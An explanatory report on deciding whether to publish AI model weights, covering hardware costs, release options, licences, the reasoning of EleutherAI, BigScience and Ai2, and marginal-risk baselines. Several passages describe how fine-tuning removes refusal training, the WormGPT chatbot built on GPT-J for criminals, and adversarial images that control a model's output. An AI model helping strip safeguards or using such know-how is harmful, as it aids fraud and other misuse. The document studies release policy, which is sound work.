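# Deciding whether to release an AI model's weights: norms, tests and evidence of misuse

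## What releasing model weights means

Once trained, an AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers called weights. A program adjusts the weights repeatedly during training, and from then on they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Copying the file costs almost nothing. Developing a leading model, however, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI and its risks.

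Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let the public use the model only through a website or programming interface. These models are called closed. Open-weight models are those whose developers post the weights online, where anyone can download, run and alter them. Developers cannot take the weights back once they have posted them, so volunteer collectives, non-profits and companies have worked out norms for deciding what to publish, when, and on what evidence.

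### Running and altering a downloaded model

To run a downloaded model, a person needs the file, some freely available software and enough memory to hold the weights, usually on graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Memory is the expensive part. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware cost for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes and needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors. These cost about $25,000 each, or $200,000 in total, not including the server. At the original two bytes per weight, with room for the longest text the model can take in, it needs twelve processors, which cost $300,000. Newer models are larger still. Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion weights.

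Few users pay such sums outright, since they can rent processors by the hour or choose a smaller model. Muse Glimmer, another Meta model, runs on a Mac or a PC with a single graphics card, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026). An August 2025 entry in *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best performance of a year or less before. So the cost of hardware keeps the largest models away from most individuals, but any given level of ability has soon become available on hardware they can afford.

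Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, which can add or remove a skill or habit. Fine-tuning every weight of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 3.25 terabytes of memory, roughly four times what the model needs to run at its original precision. Methods that need less memory leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, though the results are sometimes worse. People use fine-tuning to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking.

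Further training can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this behavior is stored in the weights, so more training can overwrite it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the cost and effort of doing so as minimal. It also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change. When OpenAI released two open-weight models, the accompanying *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that malicious parties could enhance the models' harmful capabilities.

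### One model, hosted and downloaded

Amazon (2026) released a model named Ergo on 1 December 2026. Customers can use it through Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, or download its weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026). Suppose a small law office wants to use Ergo to check contracts against a client's purchasing policy.

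With a hosted model, the office needs little more than an account. It sends each contract to the provider's servers, gets an answer, and typically pays by the amount of text. The provider can log requests, filter inputs and outputs, cut off customers who break the rules, and quickly replace the model with a corrected version. It can also raise the price or retire the model without the office's agreement.

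If the office downloads Ergo instead, its contracts stay in the building. The office pays for the machines, their electricity and someone to maintain them. The model, including its flaws, stays the same until the office changes it, for example by fine-tuning it on its own past contracts. Nobody outside can see what the staff ask. This privacy attracts firms with confidential papers, but it also hides what a fraudster does with the same file.

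### The range of release options

A developer can keep a model inside the laboratory, publish everything including the training data, or choose one of several options in between. The table uses a slightly shortened version of Bengio and colleagues' scale, with gated download added.

| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing; only the developer's staff use the model | Full control |
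| Hosted access | Send requests through an app or a programming interface | The weights, monitoring, filters and the power to cut users off |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a customised version on the developer's servers | The same, plus sight of the training data that users upload |
| Gated download | Download the weights after the developer approves the request | A list of recipients and a legal claim against any who break the terms |
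| Unrestricted weights | Download, run, alter and pass on the model without asking | No technical control |
| Full publication | Study and reuse the training data and code as well | No technical control |

Bengio and colleagues cite Google's Flamingo as a model that outsiders could not use at all, Anthropic's Claude 4 as one with hosted access, and OpenAI's GPT-5 as one that customers could fine-tune on OpenAI's servers. Llama 4 from Meta and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek are open-weight. Gated download is the least stable arrangement on the scale, because a single recipient can make the release unrestricted by uploading the file elsewhere.

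The scale measures what a developer hands over, not how many people can use it. Solaiman and colleagues stress this distinction between release and access. Many university groups can't afford to run a published model that needs $300,000 worth of processors, whereas anyone with a browser can use a closed model through a free website, including people with bad intentions and no technical skill. Publishing a model expands what a user can do with it more reliably than it increases the number of users.

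### Open-weight and open source

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". In software, the settled meaning of that phrase is that the public gets the human-readable code and the right to use, change and redistribute it for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains this definition, has extended it to AI. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires an open source AI system to come with all the necessary code, data and parameters (weights), under legal terms that the Initiative has approved.

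Open-weight models usually fall short of this in two ways. The first is that they come without the training data and code. People can run and modify a model with the weights alone, but they need the data and code to rebuild it or check what it learned from. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium, however, released the weights, data and training code of a national model it had trained on public supercomputers.

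The other shortfall is legal. Muse Spark Open has a custom licence, which *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) goes through clause by clause. Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse", and companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue need a separate agreement with Meta. Every user must also accept a list of prohibited uses, which an open source licence could not include.

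A licence gives the developer grounds to sue violators it can identify and reach, but it does not stop anyone from running the model on their own computer. Lambert expects many users to ignore Meta's licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Özcan and colleagues cite an allegation that Meta's earlier models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited.

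### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see who is running the model or why, so it cannot notice, as the provider of a hosted model can, that one user keeps asking about the same dangerous subject. It also cannot revoke access, since there is no account to close. Hugging Face and GitHub, a similar site for code, can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers. Deletion does not stop a determined wrongdoer, who can use a copy that somebody stored or re-uploaded beforehand.

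A developer that releases a model's weights can't later fix a flaw for everyone, as it could if people used the model only through its servers. It can publish a better version and hope that people switch, but anyone who wants to exploit the flaw has good reason to keep the old one.

Server-side safeguards, the filters and monitoring that a provider runs around a model, stay on the provider's machines when the weights are released. Meta therefore gave the published version of Muse Spark Open extra safety training. In the model card, as Lambert quotes it, Meta explains that it wanted to make the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails", and recommends that users add their own guardrails. The law office may well do so, but someone who downloaded the model to misuse it will not, and can try to fine-tune the extra training away.

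Because of these losses, a developer cannot undo a release, whereas it can release a closed model's weights at any time because it still has the file. The Chinese company Moonshot AI first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). It kept that promise (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot could have cancelled the release if something alarming had turned up in those twelve days, but not once the weights were public. A developer can keep its next model closed, but this doesn't remove existing copies of the last one.

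A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot undo publication. This is a reason to take care over publishing, not to rule it out, because waiting also deprives people who could have made good use of the model. Withheld weights could also be stolen, and the thieves would then have a model without the precautions that the developer might have added before a planned release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, though they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

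### Who publishes weights

Open research collectives, which train models to publish them for study, set much of the early pattern for releasing weights. EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer group and later became a non-profit, assembled the Pile, a public training dataset that other developers then used. BigScience, a large international research collaboration, published the weights, data and code of its BLOOM model under a licence that restricted use.

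The strongest open-weight models now come from companies, most of them Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). In October 2026 Lambert counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models that were better than any comparable Western model, not counting two American ones released or announced that week. Usage is similar, at least among software developers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and Mozilla found that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

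American companies have been returning to releasing open weights. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open weights since 2019. Meta's Muse Spark Open followed in October 2026 and Amazon's Ergo in December. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European publisher of open weights. Several of these companies publish some models and withhold others. Meta, for example, introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, days before Muse Spark Open came out, and kept it closed.

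### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models matters to anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights, because it indicates how soon an ability that one developer withholds is likely to be available for download from another. People usually express this gap as a lag, meaning the time since a closed model first reached the level of today's best open one.

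Epoch AI calculates the lag on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. On 29 May 2026 it estimated the lag for the period since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, which is similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months in September 2026, using data on the length of tasks AI models can complete. Older estimates were longer. A 2024 Epoch AI study, cited by Özcan and colleagues, gave a range of 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

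The most recent estimate is from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each leading open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and another 29 days had passed since then. Because a single estimate depends on how recently someone released a strong open model, Epoch AI's average is a steadier guide.

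A lag of three to six months is a fair summary for general ability, but these methods compare only models that the public can use. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The lag also varies widely by type of work. In the results that Amazon published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on one public programming test, against 75.2 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2, but only 35.7 against 70.2 on a test of scientific computing tasks. On Amazon's own set of very long tasks, the best open-weight model scored 20.5 against 72.6. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. An average of four months is therefore a poor guide to the particular ability that worries a developer, and the developer has to examine that ability directly.

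The decision follows a rough order. The developer states its reasons for publishing, then chooses existing tools and models as a baseline for measuring the release's marginal risk, which is the danger it would add. It tests the model with the safeguards removed and judges whether the results point to real harm. It reduces the danger where it can and considers whether to widen access in stages. Finally, someone with the authority to refuse the release applies a written rule to decide whether to approve it.

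## The reasons open research collectives gave for releasing models

EleutherAI began as an attempt to copy GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020 and let outsiders use only through its servers. That July, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a Discord chat server for people who wanted a version that anyone could download and study. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

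EleutherAI trained its first models on processors from a Google research programme. In March 2021 it published GPT-Neo, in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, after leaving the files in storage for months. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI admits that its members saw these models as practice and did not expect many people to care. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, followed in June, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B was then the largest language model that the public could freely download, though GPT-3 had 175 billion weights.

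The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the processors for GPT-NeoX-20B without charge. In return, EleutherAI promised to thank the company prominently, make a smaller version that would be cheaper to run, and publish the weights. They announced the deal in January 2021, a year before the model was finished, so EleutherAI had committed to publishing the model before anyone could test it. Its arguments for release are best read as a defence of that policy.

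### The case for publishing

EleutherAI first set out its reasons in a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*. Black, Biderman and colleagues, in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, the paper that came out with the weights, gave a longer version. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Important safety research needs direct access to the weights of large models.
2. Well-funded organisations can build such models whether or not a collective publishes one.
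3. Models of about GPT-3's size are not catastrophically dangerous.
4. A model well behind the best ones adds little to capability research, meaning work that makes AI more powerful.

If all four hold, publication helps safety researchers a lot and dangerous people very little. Black and colleagues were thinking mainly of research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. They thought the first AI powerful enough to transform society might work much like GPT-3, and that it would do catastrophic damage if its goals diverged from human values. If it did work like GPT-3, the results of experiments on existing language models might apply to it, provided enough people could run them in time.

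In the blog post, EleutherAI also responded to the worry that people would use language models to flood the internet with disinformation. It compared the models to Photoshop, pointing out that society adapted to doctored photographs without banning the software. It argued that hiding language models would only delay the study of countermeasures.

### What researchers did with the weights

Some research needs the weights. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out how a model reaches its answers by inspecting and altering its internal calculations, which a hosted interface seldom allows. Black and colleagues added that some abilities appear only in larger models, so a small public model was not an adequate substitute.

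In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) examined what researchers do with model weights. They searched for papers that named one of eight open-weight model families in the title or abstract, and read up to 100 of the most cited for each family. In 258 cases, or 242 after removing duplicates, researchers had used a model in a way that required its weights.

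| Use | What it involves | Share of the 258 | Possible on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapting the model to a task or subject | 67% | In a limited form |
| Examination | Analysing the weights and internal processes | 27% | In a limited form |
| Compression | Making the model smaller or cheaper to run | 27% | No |
| Modification | Other changes to the model's design or behavior | 16% | No |
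| Continued pretraining | Adding general knowledge from large datasets | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merging models, or linking text with images | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Testing computer equipment | 1% | No |

Many papers appear in several rows. Miller and colleagues also examined 137 papers that used closed models. In those studies, researchers did almost nothing with the models except send prompts and study the answers.

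The CSET counts are good evidence that published weights make more kinds of research possible, but weaker evidence for EleutherAI's argument. None of the eight model families is EleutherAI's, and the sample leaves out papers that only prompted an open model, so the 258 papers cannot show how often researchers need weights in general. More importantly, the most common use was fine-tuning, often to improve a model in an area such as chemistry or Chinese vocabulary. Safety work is easier to find among the papers that examined a model. In one study, researchers with full access to a model's internals crafted images that let them control its output more than 80% of the time. The argument made by Black and colleagues depends on publication helping alignment research more than capability research, and the CSET counts do not show whether it has.

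EleutherAI's own figures are large but provide little evidence about this balance. It reports more than 100 million downloads of its models and more than 200 papers from its own research. Biderman wrote in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, that hundreds of researchers had used EleutherAI's early models to study how language models behave.

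EleutherAI saved copies of GPT-NeoX-20B at regular points during training so that others could study how the model learned, and promised them to anyone who asked. In a history of the following year and a half, it reports that it had received no serious requests. In December 2022 it published Pythia, a set of models with 19 million to 13 billion weights designed for this kind of study, and within a week two papers had cited them. Researchers seem to have wanted a set of comparable models more than one big one.

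### Whether others would have built them anyway

In a blog post, EleutherAI argued that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, because it showed that simply making a model larger would work, and anyone with enough money could then do the same. The post lists six large models that companies and research institutes had already built, including HyperCLOVA in South Korea and Wudao 2.0 in China.

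Events soon confirmed this. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B had fallen from the largest openly available language model to a three-way tie for sixth largest, and the new largest was as big as GPT-3. Biderman later told the Senate forum that of the five largest published models, only the smallest came from the United States. The others came from the United Arab Emirates, France, China and Russia.

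These later releases were not wholly independent of EleutherAI's, however. Phang and colleagues report that many other groups used the Pile and EleutherAI's testing software, and that some EleutherAI members worked on BLOOM, one of the models that overtook GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI had predicted that others would publish models, and it helped make that prediction true by supplying them with data, tools and people.

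Well-funded organisations could train their own models, but a free download matters most to people who could not. EleutherAI answered that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors probably cause more than 99% of the harm, and that nobody can keep the technology from them. It gave no data for this. If the figure is roughly right, publishing a model makes little difference to total harm, but the difference could be larger if poorly funded criminals cause more of the harm, even though rich organisations can build their own models.

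### Misuse without catastrophe

The claim that models of this size were not catastrophically dangerous rested on the fact that GPT-3 already existed and nothing terrible had happened. This inference was shaky because OpenAI could monitor GPT-3's users and cut them off, while EleutherAI could not do either with people who downloaded its models. The conclusion was still correct, as no catastrophe followed from the release of GPT-Neo, GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B.

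Lesser misuse did follow. In 2023 a Portuguese programmer was selling WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards that he advertised on a hacking forum as a tool for illegal work. Licences cost €500 to €5,000. He told Krebs on Security (2023), a cybercrime news site, that WormGPT had run on GPT-J from the start and had about 200 paying customers. GPT-J was by then two years old and far behind the models OpenAI offered.

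It is hard to tell how much WormGPT helped its customers. A security company that tried it had it write a persuasive email asking an employee to pay a fake invoice, but the developer thought it no different from any other uncensored model, or from ChatGPT with its safeguards bypassed. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a survey of four criminal forums, found much scepticism about such tools, including accusations that some were scams. According to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the developer closed WormGPT in 2023 because of bad publicity.

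The fraud does not disprove the premise, which is only about catastrophe. A group that relies on the premise still has to count the fraud as a harm of release.

EleutherAI did accept a limit on size, writing that it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", and gave one quadrillion weights as an example. That is more than a thousand times the size of Muse Spark Open, so the example has not constrained anyone. Size is also a poor measure of danger. Black and colleagues found that GPT-J matched the full GPT-3 on a set of mathematics problems with about a thirtieth of the weights, and attributed this to better training data. A limit on what a model can do would have been harder to write, but it would have covered small, capable models as well as huge ones.

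### Trailing the frontier

Black and colleagues accepted that their release might speed up capability research and leave less time to solve alignment. They expected the effect to be small because the organisations pushing hardest for more capable models already had better ones. This is plausible for the weights themselves, since a laboratory that had trained a model with 530 billion weights, as one group had by 2022, could not have learned much from a model with 20 billion.

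Besides the weights, EleutherAI published its training code and dataset, and it taught people to train large models. Several of them took those skills to companies: Ben Wang went to OpenAI to work on language models, Leo Gao went there for alignment research, and most of the members with experience in image generation joined Stability AI. In a statement to the Senate, Biderman called open source researchers the core of innovation in AI and credited them with the key components of every large language model. That is hard to reconcile with the view that open releases barely affect capability. The 2022 claim was about a single model, so there is no outright contradiction, but a collective that counts faster innovation as a benefit of openness must also count it among the risks.

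Two of the premises depended on the models being weak, because a model near the frontier may be dangerous in ways that nobody has yet seen and may well teach competitors something. The premise about well-funded organisations is also less secure for a new and expensive model, which fewer of them can match. The need for access doesn't depend on the models being weak. Black and colleagues wanted safety researchers to have models "as close to the cutting edge as possible", while reassuring critics that their own model "significantly trails the state of the art". A public model closer to the frontier is more useful for safety research, but its publisher has a weaker case for saying that it changes nothing.

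Black and colleagues at EleutherAI wrote that their case "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release" and told other developers to think carefully about their own. They were releasing a model with a ninth as many weights as GPT-3. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro is close behind the best closed models, cannot simply reuse their argument. A university group with a small model still can, if it has checked that the model is behind in the abilities that matter.

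### BLOOM and its restricted licence

BigScience, the year-long collaboration of about a thousand participants that produced BLOOM, started from similar values. It wanted people who had not helped build the model, particularly speakers of the languages it covered, to be able to examine it. But it considered some uses unacceptable and tried to address them in the licence.

BigScience's participants first considered forbidding commercial use. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) explains that they gave this up because commercial use was hard to define, and whether somebody made money often had little to do with whether they did harm. BigScience instead wrote a licence with 13 prohibited uses, drawing on its ethical charter, the model's documentation and the European Union's draft AI Act. *BLOOM* (2022) explains that the licence covers the weights, while the code has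 an ordinary open source licence. Anyone may adapt the model and pass it on, but they must bind their own users to the same restrictions (BigScience, 2022).

The licence also reserves a right to restrict prohibited uses "remotely or otherwise". BigScience has no way to exercise this right over downloaded copies, so in practice it could only complain or sue.

Licensors can enforce use restrictions only if they know about violations. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an early proposal for licences with such restrictions, acknowledged that enforcement had limits. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Use-restricted licences accounted for 12.1% and open source ones for 61.5%. McDuff and colleagues support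 use restrictions, but they describe the tools for detecting violations as "severely lacking" and expect small organisations to struggle to find out what people do with their models.

WormGPT's developer advertised openly and gave an interview, so EleutherAI could have pursued him under a licence like BLOOM's, but only after he had begun selling the service. Such a licence is more likely to deter a company with a reputation and a legal department, and honest users can learn from it what the model's developers regard as unsafe.

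### OLMo and full publication

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released its first OLMo models in 2024 along with the training data, the code, the testing tools and more than 500 intermediate versions of each model. Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* argues that safety has to be part of every step of training, and that outsiders can study it properly only if they can see every step.

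*OLMo* (2024) covers misuse in a few sentences of its ethics statement. Ai2 accepts that people may use the models to cause harm, and expects openness to speed up research on preventing it. It adds that other developers had published comparable models under very permissive licences in the previous year, so a stricter licence "would not remove the overall risk in the field". This claim is narrower than EleutherAI's prediction about what rich organisations could build, because Ai2 could point to models that people had already downloaded. It is also easier to check, though Ai2 did not report a comparison of the harm people could do with those models and with its own.

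Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) gives several examples of outside researchers using material released alongside model weights. In one, Arb Research and several universities used OLMo 3's training data and intermediate versions to show that paraphrased test questions in the data can make a model look better than it is. They could not have shown this with the weights alone. The essay makes a strong case that full publication benefits science, but it does not discuss misuse.

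### What small developers test, and what they leave out

Before release, the projects tested their models mostly for things other than deliberate misuse. Black and colleagues measured GPT-NeoX-20B's performance on language, factual knowledge and mathematics, but addressed its dangers through argument rather than tests. Jernite and colleagues described tests of how BLOOM represents language internally, how well it performs useful tasks, and what social biases it shows. They warned that the bias tests could reveal cases of bias but could not prove that a bias was absent.

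Ai2 measured how often OLMo produced toxic text about groups of people. The score was 81.4% for the base model and 1.7% after two rounds of further training to make it a safer assistant. Ai2 made both versions available to download. It added more tests for its later models. Those in *Olmo 3* (2025) include HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.

Refusal tests are worth running, but their results depend on how the tester asks. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3.1 complied with 0.2% of harmful requests in English, but with between 11.9% and 13.7% when the prompts were in other languages. A high refusal score also doesn't show how much the model would help a criminal who had first trained the refusals away.

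Lack of money only partly explains this. EleutherAI was a volunteer group with borrowed processors, but Ai2 has paid staff, and in August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded $152 million to an open-model project led by an Ai2 researcher. Ai2 (2025) describes "openness first" as the principle behind every release that year. When publication is the default, nobody has to show that a model is safe enough before release, and tests of misuse are easy to put off.

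A group without a safety team can still run public refusal tests in every language its model supports, which takes processor time but little expertise. It can compare its model's worrying abilities with those of models already available for download. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* later investigated. BigScience collected test proposals from its participants and put them into a common format at a hackathon, which suggests that volunteers will do such work if it is short and sociable.

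Long expert testing is harder for volunteer groups. Phang and colleagues report that volunteers drifted away from projects or delivered late, and EleutherAI's leaders found that people would not do boring work without pay. A small group that sees a serious warning sign in biology or hacking will probably need outside specialists, and should hold back the weights until it has found them.

### Who decides in a volunteer group

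EleutherAI had no formal membership, so anyone could join the server, call themselves a member and start a project. Phang and colleagues wrote that the group thought seriously about its major releases, but they don't mention a committee or vote. They also wrote that the group relied on "community norms" to keep people from spreading dangerous information in its public discussions.

With GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, the team made its final checks when the processors were ready and started training "without any dissenting responses". In early February 2022 it announced that it would release the weights on the 9th, and opened the model to the public on a hosted service in the meantime. The members spent the week before the release frantically benchmarking and writing the paper, rather than looking for problems while they could still cancel. By their own account, the public announcement had committed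 them to the date whether or not they were ready.

Silence in a chat channel is a poor form of consent, because people don't object if they are asleep, busy, new to the group or assume that someone else has thought about it. In practice, whoever holds the files and controls the processors decides, and these people have usually worked on the model for months and want to release it. A supplier may also have a say, as CoreWeave did by making publication part of the deal.

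BigScience was more deliberate. It had working groups for ethics, law and evaluation. *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, describes the licence as the product of several conversations between many of the participants. Those conversations were about the terms for releasing BLOOM, since releasing it was the project's purpose.

Leahy left EleutherAI in 2022 to found a company, Conjecture. In its written history, the collective joked that he wanted a place where he could legally force employees to keep dangerous ideas to themselves, which a group organised on a chat server can't do to its members. EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in early 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff, so it can at least make specific people responsible for a release. It publicly lists safeguards for open-weight models as part of its work, but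 gives no rule for when it would withhold a model. Before it starts training or promises anyone the weights, an informal group could take a step towards such a rule by naming two or three people who can stop the release.

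## Choosing the baseline for measuring added risk

Ai2 defended its release of OLMo by pointing to comparable models that people could already download, and EleutherAI made a similar case about models that rich organisations could build. Both argued that their releases added little to a danger that would exist without them. This added danger is usually called marginal risk. Its size depends on what the developer compares the release with, so the same test results can lead to a low or a high estimate.

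### What marginal risk measures

Marginal risk is the result of a subtraction:

> marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. For a crime that people attempt many times, it is roughly the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the damage each success does. A release can change any of these numbers. A model that writes more convincing scam emails raises the share that succeed, while one that only makes them cheaper to write may raise the number of attempts.

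Both terms must describe the same threat, the same kind of actor and the same period. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines each of its scenarios by a grade of attacker, a type of target and a method. In one, criminals break into a small company through a public-facing application and hold its data to ransom. The study estimates the risk when attackers get no significant benefit from AI, then the risk when all of them use it fully. For the first estimate, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. The difference between the two estimates is the risk added by AI as a whole. A developer deciding whether to release one model needs a narrower comparison, because attackers will have other AI models either way.

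The choice of actor can change the result, because a model that greatly helps a lone beginner may add nothing for a state laboratory. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing the actor by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would fix this description before testing, as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. A developer then couldn't look at the results and pick the attacker the model helped least.

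Developers should also state the added risk in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is much more serious than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divided the assessment of marginal risk into six steps and worked through two cases: using AI to search software for security flaws, and using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

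| Step | Searching for software flaws | Sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individual hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated search tools | People used Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
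| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Platforms can take images down, but the software is widespread |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model | Vast numbers of images and several documented incidents |
| 5. Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models | Nobody can recall the models, but sites can remove versions adapted for this purpose |
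| 6. Assumptions and uncertainty | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and use them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
| Conclusion | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

The image case shows that a model can add risk even when an existing tool can do the same thing. EleutherAI had compared language models to Photoshop, to which society had adapted. Photoshop could already produce these images, but only if the user was skilled. Once somebody had adapted an open image model to depict a particular person, people without that skill could use it, and many such models ran on an iPhone or a MacBook.

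The low figure for software flaws dates from February 2024 and should not be reused for a new model. It rests on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI may favour attackers in the short term, and notes that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release over cybersecurity concerns. The sixth step is useful here because it shows anyone relying on the old result which assumption to check first.

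### What earlier studies had left out

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse commonly associated with open models. They judged six incomplete. Four of the six, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence of marginal risk, and the other two, on voice-cloning scams and intimate images, offered some.

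The gaps were often basic. The disinformation study showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not count the cost of spreading it, such as running fake accounts that platforms don't detect. Kapoor and colleagues thought this was likely to be the larger expense. The biological study examined whether untrained people could obtain a pandemic virus with a model's help, but did not compare that help with information on the internet. Two experiments published in 2024 made this comparison and found that language models gave no significant advantage in finding the information, but the models they tested are now very old.

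The one complete study was about child sexual abuse material. As its baseline, it found that less than 1% of the material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. It then traced most of the generated material to Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models, and examined why watermarks and other defences were failing.

These results show that the evidence was thin in early 2024, not that the risk was low. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. Several co-authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including EleutherAI, Meta and Hugging Face, which is a reason to check their scoring. Sceptics can check it because the co-authors gave a written justification for every score.

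Even the first step still seems to be uncommon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the six steps cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of, and provide no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of publishing.

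### Three baselines for one model

Suppose that a beginner's attack succeeds 3% of the time with help from a new open-weight model whose safeguards the attacker has removed. The figures in this example are invented.

| What the attacker would use otherwise | Success rate | Difference made by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and textbooks | 1.0% | +2.0 points |
| Strongest open-weight model | 2.8% | +0.2 points |
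| Strongest closed model, with its safeguards working | 1.5% | +1.5 points |
| Strongest closed model, if it had no safeguards | 4.0% | −1.0 point |

Suppose a new model triples the success rate of someone who has only a library and a search engine, but barely changes that of someone who has already downloaded the best competing open-weight model. The first result measures what AI has contributed so far, including this model, and the second measures what this release contributes. Marginal risk should therefore be measured against the best tool the attacker could actually get, which here is the competing open-weight model.

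Studies of biological, chemical and cyber risks have typically used internet search as the baseline, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This baseline changes slowly, so results from different years are roughly comparable. But it may exaggerate what a single release adds, because almost nobody in 2026 is limited to a search engine.

Comparing a new model with the strongest open-weight model avoids that exaggeration, and is practical because any developer can download the open-weight model and run the same tests on it. Published scores are a weaker substitute. A LessWrong post titled *how far behind are open models* put open models about four to six months behind closed ones on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions were secret. If public scores overstate what existing open models can do, they set the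 baseline too high, and a new model that is more dangerous than existing ones can appear to add no risk.

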